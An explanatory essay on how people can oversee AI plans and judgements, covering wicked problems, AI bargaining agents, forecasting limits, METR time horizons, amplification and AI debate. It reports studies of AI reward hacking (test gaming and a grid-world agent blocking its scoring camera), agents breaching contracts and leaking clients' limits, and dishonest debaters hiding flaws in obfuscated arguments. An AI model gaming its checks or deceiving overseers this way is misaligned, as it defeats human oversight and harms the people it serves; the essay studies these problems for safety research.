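Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that most questions of public policy have neither an agreed objective nor a reliable test. They called these problems wicked, and contrasted them with tame ones such as forcing checkmate in five moves. They gave ten criteria:

1. Nobody can state the problem fully in advance, because each way of describing it already points to a solution.
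2. Planners stop when they run out of time or money, since nothing in the problem tells them they have finished.
3. Solutions are better or worse, rather than true or false.
4. There is no immediate or final test, because the consequences go on for years.
5. Every attempt has lasting effects, so planners can't experiment freely.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions.
7. Each problem is unique in some way that may turn out to matter most.
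8. Each problem can be seen as a symptom of another.
9. People can explain the problem in several ways, and the explanation they choose determines the remedy.
10. Planners have "no right to be wrong", because other people live with the results.

Rittel and Webber accepted the mathematics of optimisation, but wrote that choosing the constraints and the measure of performance is "the wicked part of the problem", and that searching for the best plan is probably less important. Even after a plan is carried out, the evidence may do little to settle whether it worked. In one of their examples, a city hires more police to reduce street crime, and both arrests and offences rise. Supporters can reply that crime would have risen further without the extra officers, that it is too early to tell, or that the policy was meant to increase arrests.

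Some of the criteria are too strong. Planners can sometimes experiment. Stockholm tried a congestion charge for seven months in 2006 and then held a referendum on whether to keep it. People can also judge parts of a plan when they can't agree on the whole. Engineers can check whether a motorway bridge will carry its load, and residents can count the homes it would replace. An overseer could ask an AI system for several plans, each with a proof that it is best for a different objective, which would at least make the disagreement about values explicit. AI-mediated deliberation might then help a group choose between the plans.

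Wicked problems limit what people can evaluate, but this has little to do with human cognitive capacity. A village of 200 people can argue for years about where to put one road, although everyone understands both routes. These cases therefore give little support to the claim that people cannot oversee some problems *because* those problems exceed human cognition. A capable AI system could still make matters worse by arguing persuasively for whichever plan it favours.

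### Williams's argument for a new collective intelligence

If no one person can judge such plans, perhaps a better-organised group could. Andy E. Williams argues in *Why Linear AI Safety Hits a Wall* that this is the only way to keep AI safe. He says that oversight currently grows in proportion to the number of overseers, so twice as many auditors can check twice as many systems, but the number of ways AI systems can interact grows exponentially. That is right if any group of systems might behave in a new way, because ten systems form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each extra system roughly doubles that number. If only pairs matter, the growth is slower but still faster than proportional, from 45 pairs among ten systems to 190 among twenty. Overseers can also limit which systems communicate, which prevents most of these interactions.

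Williams proposes what he calls decentralised collective intelligence. People and AI systems would exchange meanings instead of raw data through a shared "conceptual space". They would correct one another's ideas by "semantic backpropagation". Safety checks would take place throughout the network, without a central authority. He expects the approach to help with climate change and inequality too.

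Markets give Williams a precedent, since they solve problems that no participant could. But Hayek could explain how a shortage raises the price, which gives people a reason to use less. Williams doesn't explain in comparable detail how the network would recognise a dangerous system or what would happen when its members disagreed, so it is hard to say what result would count against the idea. He expects the goal itself to emerge from many inputs, which leaves the wicked part of the problem unsolved. He acknowledges that critics call the approach "unproven" and says it is stuck because laboratories want results before they pay for the large pilots that would produce them. A small test seems possible, though, in which researchers plant errors in 100 AI-written programs and compare how many a group of reviewers finds with and without the shared conceptual space.

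### AI agents that bargain for people

More concretely, people have started to let AI agents negotiate for them. Agents might be able to explore all 499,500 possible deals between pairs in a group of a thousand people, which the people couldn't do themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) mentions economists' speculation about a "Coasean Singularity" (after Ronald Coase), in which agents make bargaining so cheap that people can reach agreements tailored to each case. The overseer is then often an ordinary customer who wants to know whether her agent got her a good deal.

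People may not be able to tell when an AI agent has bargained poorly for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees after interviewing each of them for less than ten minutes. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without consulting anyone once trading began. The company also ran three other versions of the market whose deals didn't count, and in two of them some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus got $2.68 more for an item as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku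 results.

The researchers could see the difference because they had sold the same goods several times, but a customer with one agent and one deal has nothing to compare it with. She can still notice some mistakes, such as when one participant's agent bought him exactly the snowboard he already owned. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of how agents should fill the gaps when people state their preferences incompletely. This agent had evidently inferred the participant's taste correctly without accounting for what he already owned.

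Letting people approve each of an AI's moves is a safeguard, but it may reduce the gains from using the AI. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. The researchers had assigned each chip's value to each player, so they could calculate the best possible total with a linear programme. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had reached about 54% of that total. Access to an AI delegate that acted without approval raised this by about 8 percentage points, though the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Access to an AI adviser made almost no difference. Trades that began with the adviser's help created more value than trades players proposed alone, but players often changed or ignored its suggestions. Even so, 44% of players chose the adviser as their favourite, while 19%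 chose the delegate. Each turn lasted only a minute, and the AI took about ten seconds of that, so haste may explain some of the poor edits.

It is often easier to check whether an agent keeps its word than whether it made a good deal. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had leading models negotiate and then carry out simulated supply contracts. About 15% of the contracts the models accepted weren't good for both sides, but the researchers could tell this only because they had set both sides' payoffs. Breaches were visible in the record of payments and deliveries. When GPT-5.6 Sol played a customer dealing with a cooperative supplier, it broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the final payment once all the goods had arrived. The models had been told only to maximise their own payoff. Breaches became much rarer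 when the researchers forbade the models to break a contract first, or told them that they would deal with the same partner again.

A customer's overseer can do something similar with the agent's log. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) turned five duties from the law of agency into automatic checks. These include whether the agent accepted less than the client's limit, asked permission when it had to, or revealed something confidential. The overseer doesn't need to know what the best deal would have been. Across 17 models, 48% of agreements breached loyalty, authority or confidentiality. One agent, offered a credit of $140, revealed that its client would settle for $145, and she received $145. Liu tested only models that anyone can download and run, with little or no extended reasoning, so the best current agents may do better. The checks can also miss a limit that an agent reveals in a paraphrase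 or through the pattern of its offers.

*Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) suggests keeping separate records of what the client disclosed, how the system translated it into a specification, and what the system then did. A reviewer can then find where a decision departed from the client's wishes. The error with the second snowboard probably arose at disclosure, since a ten-minute interview may never have covered what the man already owned.

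Such checks cover one agent at a time, and a market full of faithful agents can still produce a bad result. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that existing technical standards cover whether an agent can reach a resource, pay for it and prove its identity, but not who gets the resource when many agents want it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a problem that even free and instant bargaining wouldn't solve. Suppose each of ten companies can save £3 million by replacing workers with AI, and the workers it dismisses then spend £5 million less, with the loss spread evenly across all ten. Automating leaves a company £2.5 million better off than not automating, whatever the others do, but if all ten automate, each ends up £2 million worse off than if none had. Their agents could quickly draft an agreement not to automate, but each company would still gain by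 staying out of it. An overseer who checked the logs would find that every agent had acted in its own company's interest.

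## Long-horizon planning: judging a plan before its results are in

In the automation example, each company would see its savings within months, but the lost sales might take years to show up in its accounts. Overseers often have to approve or reject such plans long before the results are in. A plan can be hard to judge because it branches, because the planner's model of the world may be wrong, or because results come so late that nobody gets much practice at judging such plans. Many plans have all three problems, but each problem needs a different remedy.

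### Plans that branch

Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-step plan for a trade negotiation, and the other country can react to each step in three ways. The plan then has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible outcomes. The overseer can read the ten steps the system would take if the talks went as expected, but even if all of them are sensible, she learns very little from them about the other 59,048 cases. Reviewing every case for ten minutes would take her nearly five years of full-time work. Even if the other side reacts as predicted 90% of the time at each step, the talks will go as expected throughout only about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

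She could check a random sample instead. If she draws 300 cases in proportion to how likely they are, and the plan works in all of them, she can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. That would be good enough for many plans whose main uncertainty is the weather. It would be much less reassuring for a plan that faces an opponent, who will look for the cases in which it fails and try to bring them about.

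Some branching plans have a short proof that covers every case. In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 40, and whoever takes the last match wins. The player who goes second can always win by bringing each round's total up to four, so she answers one match with three, two with two, and three with one. The pile is empty after ten rounds, and she takes the last match. Her opponent has three choices in each round, so there are again 59,049 possible games, but a person can verify that the rule wins them all without checking each one. An overseer can ask an AI system for a plan with a rule like this. Often nobody knows such a rule, and one proposal for judging plans without one is to have two AI systems debate which branch would go wrong.

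The rule works only because the game allows exactly three moves. In a real negotiation, the other government might fall halfway through the talks, and if nobody had listed that as a possible reaction, the overseer could check all 59,049 cases and still miss the one that happened.

### Wrong models of the world

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how well people manage systems they don't fully understand. In *The Logic of Failure* (1996), he describes an experiment in which 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a computer model of a small town, with almost unlimited powers. Some left the town prosperous and others ruined it. Intelligence test scores didn't predict who would do well, but the better mayors asked more often why things happened and tested their ideas before relying on them. In another experiment, 12 people governed Tanaland, a simulated farming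 region in Africa. A typical participant improved medical care and the food supply, so the population grew. Several good years followed, and an inspector visiting then would probably have praised the plan, but the population outgrew the food supply and there was a famine.

Dörner's team wrote the rules of both simulations, so someone who understood real towns well could still have failed in Lohhausen. The participants were also new to the job. The experiments therefore show how people cope with an unfamiliar system, and an overseer judging an AI system's plan in a field she doesn't know is in the same position.

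John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that people make mistakes about stocks (quantities that build up or run down) and flows (the rates at which they do so) even when they have all the information they need. In *All Models Are Wrong* (2002), he reports giving 172 MIT management students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. Almost all (94%) could say when the most people entered, but only 42% could say when the store was fullest and 30% when it was emptiest. Students could have found the fullest point from the graph, because it comes when the number of people leaving each minute overtakes the number entering.

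Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney found the same mistake in reasoning about the climate. For *Understanding public complacency about climate change* (2007), they asked 212 MIT graduate students to sketch how emissions would have to change for the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to level off. Of these, 84% drew graphs that violated the conservation of matter, typically by leaving emissions above the rate at which nature removes the gas, so that the amount in the atmosphere would keep rising.

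An overseer with a spreadsheet can avoid these mistakes if she notices that she is dealing with a stock. But the spreadsheet won't help her check whether her model is right. She needs evidence about the world to do that, and for a long plan much of that evidence doesn't exist yet.

### How far ahead people can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that the experts did only slightly better on average than if they had given every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts did best on questions about the next year, and that their accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing on questions about three to five years ahead.

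In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock's team found that the most accurate participants, whom they called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away better than ordinary participants predicted events 100 days away. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead on slow-moving questions. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. How far ahead an overseer can usefully judge therefore depends a lot on the subject.

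People can also fail to predict results that are only a few weeks away. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and measures which one leads more of them to buy something, for example. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, showed screenshots from 50 real tests to 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience running A/B tests and asked which version had won. They were right 48.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. They did no better on the answers they felt most confident about, and a majority vote of all 15 was right in 24 of the 50 cases.

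Yet the practitioners agreed strongly with each other. The correlation between their answers was $\rho = 0.54$, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{15}{1+14 \times 0.54} \approx 1.8.$$

Fifteen experts were therefore about as informative as two. They apparently shared the same ideas about what makes a good web page, and these ideas had little to do with what visitors did. An overseer who found such a panel nearly unanimous might feel reassured but would have learned almost nothing. AI advisers may not help much either, since Dooskin found that two Gemini models agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the real results.

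The study comes from a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests and describes the result as exploratory. Its 50 tests are too few to rule out a little skill, and the practitioners saw only screenshots, without knowing who the visitors were. But practitioners also predicted poorly in an earlier survey by Ronny Kohavi, which Dooskin cites. More than 200 of them predicted the results of eight real tests, with a prize for anyone who got six right. They averaged 2.3 correct predictions, and nobody won the prize.

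Poor foresight does little damage in web design, because the company can test a design and see how it performs. Designers also get plenty of practice. Someone who gets a result every working day will have seen about 5,000 after 20 years, while someone whose results take five years will have seen four. Four results are also too few to show whom to trust. An adviser who guesses by coin flip has a one in sixteen chance of being right all four times, so among 100 such advisers about six will have a perfect record. An organisation can start many five-year plans at once, but the results will all arrive late, and a single recession may spoil them all.

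### Judging by outcome or by process

An overseer who can't wait for a plan's outcome can judge its steps instead. Researchers also choose between outcomes and steps when they train AI systems. Outcome supervision bases the reward on the final result, while process supervision bases it on the steps.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Both led to about the same number of wrong answers, but models trained only on the answers more often reached a right one by faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used harder problems and trained one model with each kind of feedback to pick the best of many attempted solutions. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the one trained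 on outcomes. In both studies, though, people could tell whether a step was right. This is rarely so clear in a long plan, because whether a step is good depends on what comes after it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for that case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system in state $s$ learns to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\text{all later rewards}],$$

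so it will accept a low reward now if this sets up a high one later. Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), it learns to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

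In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program could pass. Its measured score rose while its performance on a separate set of good tests stayed low. MONA did not reward the model for writing tests that made the program easier to write. Its measured score was lower, but its programs were much better. In another experiment, set in a simple grid world, ordinary training taught an agent to block the camera that recorded its score so that it could score twice. MONA prevented the cheating in both experiments without anyone having to detect it.

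Outcome supervision rewards whatever led to a good measured result, including luck and tampering. It would reward a company that bet its reserves on a coin toss and won, even though the plan was terrible. Process supervision instead rewards what the overseer thinks will work, including bad ideas that sound convincing. MONA doesn't remove this problem, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because a system can still gain from a single action that misleads the overseer, such as flattery.

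MONA also depends on the overseer's foresight, which may be close to guessing for outcomes five years away. Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy approval could work well in their experiments. That is encouraging if overseers' mistakes are random, but the A/B practitioners mostly made the same ones. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could come from prediction markets or whole research projects instead of one person's opinion. It must not be based on the action's observed outcome, because that would bring back the incentive to cheat.

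People who approve only steps they understand will also reject some good ones. In a 2016 Go match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and only later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move would probably have forbidden it. Rewarding strange moves is safe in Go because the rules define winning exactly. In most other work, a strange plan that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the score, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing such discoveries when the systems are future ones much more capable than people. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on existing systems, because those systems could still do only limited harm.

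### What people can measure now

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described what might happen if developers go on rewarding outcomes anyway. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. Training a system to persuade voters is fairly easy because anyone can count the votes, but training one to help voters work out what is true is much harder. Similarly, a police force can learn to reduce reported crime faster than it can learn to prevent crime. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can. For a while, people would notice the worst effects and improve the measures. Eventually, he fears, the systems would become so good at keeping the measures high that people could no longer correct them.

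A fishery shows how this could happen without any deception. Suppose a bay holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, and the fish increase by 10% a year before the fleet takes its catch. The fleet could take 100 tonnes a year for ever. An AI manager that earns its reward from each year's catch lets it take 150 instead. After $n$ years, the stock is

$$1500 - 500 \times 1.1^{n}$$

tonnes, so the larger catch continues for 11 years and the fish run out in the twelfth. An overseer who reviewed the catch every year would approve the plan 11 times.

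She could do better by counting the fish, which would be down 5% after the first year. The usual answer to Christiano is that people can find early signs of late results, such as this one, split a long plan into stages, and keep the power to stop it at each stage. This works well if somebody knows which sign to look for and trusts the measurement. A 5% fall might only be a survey error, and if the fish increase by 15% a year, the catch of 150 tonnes could go on for ever. Stopping also has to be possible. After eight years the bay would still hold about 430 tonnes of fish and could recover if the fishing stopped, but some plans begin with a step that nobody can undo.

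Market prices can also give early evidence of a plan's distant results. If the government sold permanent fishing permits, their price would fall as soon as buyers expected the fish to run out, even if this year's catch was good. But the price would be only as accurate as the buyers' forecasts.

### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27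 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

These figures measure how difficult a task AI can do, not how long it can work alone, and it usually finishes much faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. A task that does count is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A computer can check the result of such work as soon as it is done. In contrast, a committee might choose a site for nuclear waste in an afternoon, but the result won't be known for ten thousand years. A long time horizon is therefore no evidence that a model can make good plans for the distant future, or that people can judge them.

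METR (2026) warned in January that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught". All the tasks in its set were self-contained, while most projects that last months involve working with other people. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to 6,000, about three years of one person's work, in about 28 months, or early 2029. But it still wouldn't be clear whether a model with that horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular advice.

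Human task time is also an uneven scale for measuring AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from tasks that take humans three minutes to tasks that take 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times barely changed the horizons' doubling time, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

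Even specialists find the trend hard to predict a few months ahead. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the horizon would most likely be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to her January forecast, although the tasks had changed in the meantime.

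AI does less well on ordinary work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents sped up the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) estimates that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are 33 times as long on METR's tests as they are for the same models inside OpenAI. Naam extrapolated the METR figure from other benchmarks, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but a large gap is plausible because real work is messier and often has no automatic check.

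The gap also appears in tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. The article also notes that reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is slow to confirm. A model that had to learn from five-year results would get as few lessons from each plan as a person does. It could practise on simulated plans, which take minutes, but it would also learn the simulation's errors.

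## Extending the human judge through decomposition and debate

An overseer would need nearly five years to review all 59,049 outcomes of the trade plan, but she might need only ten minutes if somebody showed her the one outcome in which the plan fails. For about a decade, AI safety researchers have looked for ways to use AI systems to narrow what a person has to review in this way, so that nobody has to make a judgement bigger than one person can handle.

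### Amplification

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, reviews ways to combine many workers who each have 15 minutes for a short task. Suppose each worker can pass ten subquestions to others, who can do the same, down to six levels below the first worker. Up to 1,111,111 people then contribute about 139 years of full-time work, though none works for more than 15 minutes.

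Christiano and colleagues proposed a method called amplification in 2018. A person breaks a question into subquestions, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines their answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer on its own. At first the system answers at random, so the person can answer only simple questions, and the system learns to answer those. The improved copies then help her answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

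Their main example is a choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Training an AI on the actual results would mean waiting ten years for each one. Instead, the person might ask which design would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. The copies can split these questions further, for instance by estimating construction and maintenance costs separately. When she combines the answers, she also decides how to weigh cost against usefulness, and the system learns her values from this. The division of labour needn't be efficient, because the system can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

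Christiano and his co-authors tested the method on five small computing tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The system learned all five from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program replaced the person, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions.

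Christiano had earlier imagined the limit of this process, in which a person can consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies, without end. He hoped that this tree of people would reach the conclusions she would reach if she had an enormous amount of time to think. Nobody knows whether it would. A worker who sees one document for 15 minutes probably won't realize that the research question is wrong, the way a historian might after ten years in an archive.

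Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts that small pieces of reasoning can be combined into good judgement. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it) argues that people can't introspect on much of what they use to understand each other. For example, an assistant who is told to tidy up a contract knows not to change the price, but she couldn't list everything else she knows not to change. If people can pass on only what fits into small pieces, Dai expects the resulting overseer to be overly literal, with no common-sense grasp of language and no independent judgement of what users want. Christiano replied that the system could draw on outside information, including human expertise, as long as it learned a good policy for using it. That would supply missing knowledge, but the workers would still need to decide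 which sources to trust, which takes the kind of judgement Dai thinks they lack.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He writes that Christiano's answers to individual objections seem to make other difficulties worse, and that he can see no concrete setup in which the whole scheme works. The computing experiments address this objection only for tasks that a program can split into parts.

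### The debate game

Amplification depends on a person asking the right subquestions. In debate, an opponent has a reason to find them for her. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game as follows:

1. Two AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
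5. One wins and the other loses, and training rewards winning.

Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument, rather than listing everything relevant about the two places, until one of them has no reply that would change the judge's mind. A debater that changes its answer partway through, for example to Hawaii, loses.

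A false answer should lose because it has a flaw somewhere that the opponent gains by pointing out. The debater who gave the answer can defend it only with another false statement, which has a flaw too, and each exchange narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it herself. An honest debater always has a true reply. Irving and his co-authors claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Neither debater has to lie, since each chooses its own answer, but each must gain from the other's loss. Otherwise, two systems both rewarded for seeming honest could agree on the same falsehood.

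Debate can settle some claims that have no short certificate. A delivery driver can't easily confirm that no tour is shorter than 890 km. In a debate, the opponent has to name a shorter tour or concede, and she can check any tour it names by adding up the distances. More generally, if $H$ is the judge's procedure and $q$ the question, the first debater can win a debate of $n$ statements exactly when

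$$\exists x_1\, \forall x_2\, \exists x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots, x_n) = 1,$$

that is, when it has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent says, it has a reply, and so on to the end. With one statement, this is the definition of NP. With two, it covers the claim about the shortest tour.

Irving and his co-authors proved that if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and problems that seem much harder, such as perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

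The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. If the opponent misses a shorter tour, the driver will accept a false claim. The theorem also assumes that the judge applies $H$ without mistakes, and that such a game can define the right answer. Irving and his co-authors call the result an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

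### Checking one statement in a million

One of their examples is a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. There are 82,025 primes below $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Suppose one debater, the proposer, claims there are 82,026. The rules require it to split this total, so it says that 43,390 of the primes are below 524,288 and 38,636 are not. These counts add up to the claimed total, so the judge has no objection yet, but at least one must be wrong. The other debater, the challenger, picks the second. The proposer splits that range in two, the challenger again picks a half whose count is wrong, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number that the proposer claims is prime.

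The judge can settle this by dividing the number by each of the 172 primes below 1,024. There are 1,048,576 possible final statements, one for each number, but she has to check only one of them, along with 20 additions. If the proposer had given the correct total and split it correctly each time, the challenger would have had no error to find.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that such savings are possible for every problem that debate can solve efficiently. In one version, the proposer writes out the result of every step of a computation, where each step combines two earlier values. The challenger points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with 1,048,576 steps, she reads 20 bits (zeros or ones) to learn which step is in dispute, and three more bits for its result and its two inputs. The proof again assumes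 all-powerful debaters.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The challenger in the prime-counting debate can tell which half is wrong because a computer can count the primes below a million almost instantly. In other debates, the challenger may not be able to tell. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

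A simple example uses the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Fast tests can show that this number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest proposer says that it is prime, and splits this into two claims, that the number has no prime factor below some number $X$ and that it has none above $X$. The challenger knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably tell which one at every split, it could factor the number, which is practically impossible.

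Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard and that failing to find them means little. In the physics debates, they found no comparable way to expose a dishonest argument. The honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 statements with less than half of it written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a statement to side with the honest debater.

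Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of which is false, and a debater needs an hour of computing to test a step. Testing them all would take 114 years. If the debaters test 1,000 steps at random, they have a 0.1% chance of finding the false one. Now suppose an equally long argument is correct, but a dishonest challenger insists it contains a mistake. The judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases: a very long argument, 1,000 steps that passed, and two debaters who disagree about the rest.

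A dishonest debater can construct such arguments without unusual cunning. It picks a claim that would support its answer and that has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It defends this claim with another of the same sort, and so on. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Random checks still work for arguments whose conclusions hold despite many errors. Suppose the conclusion is wrong only when at least 1,000 of the million steps are false. If it is wrong, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a false step. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no argument that is either this robust or short enough to check in full. They expect the problem to affect amplification too, since a person can also split a question into parts that nobody can answer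 reliably.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring the proposer to write out every step in a form that a person could judge. The challenger checks every step and points to one, and the judge examines only that step. The challenger can find the flaw because no step is too hard for it to test, and its work is roughly proportional to the length of the argument. An honest debater therefore wins with a realistic amount of computing even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. For example, a misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions, but the human judge would only have to read a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is.

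The method also allows for disagreement between human judges. Suppose the proposer is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of its methods. It has to estimate the probability that a person would agree the study is flawed. If it estimates 75% and the challenger objects, several people judge the study, and the proposer wins if close to 75% of them find it flawed.

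The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in the judges' opinions. With the constants in the published proof, even a fairly insensitive argument would need millions of judgements of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually far larger than necessary, so a practical version would probably need many fewer.

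A more serious limit is that the complete argument must exist and be short enough to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short for an AI system may be far too long in a form people can judge. For example, if the length of the human version were the cube of the AI version's, a 1,000-step argument would become a billion steps long.

### Probabilities from the opponent

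In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025) return to splitting a claim a little at a time, but change what each debater does. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question for a human judge.

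Suppose a prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. In the original game, the challenger has to guess and will probably guess wrong. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but give a 0% chance that all ten are true. To gain much, the prover has to find a subclaim whose probability is badly wrong, but it doesn't know which one is false. If it picks a true one, the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. The prover therefore no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

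With $k$ rounds left, the prover's reward for the round is

$$\rho^{-k}\, a\,(v-\hat p).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimator's probability for the current claim, and $a$ is 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The value $v$ is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false, according to a random draw from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of subclaims. In the last round, the human judge sets $v$. If the estimator gave a probability of 0.3 to a statement that the judge finds true, a prover that called this too low earns 0.7. The factor $\rho^{-k}$ makes later rewards larger, so an honest prover can make up for early losses when the debate reaches the judge. A prover that can't find any errors gets little more than a small initial reward, which on average depends on whether its answer is right.

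Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that an estimator that practises against a prover can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at a time. With ten subclaims, that term alone is about a billion, so the method is realistic only if the prover splits a claim into very few parts.

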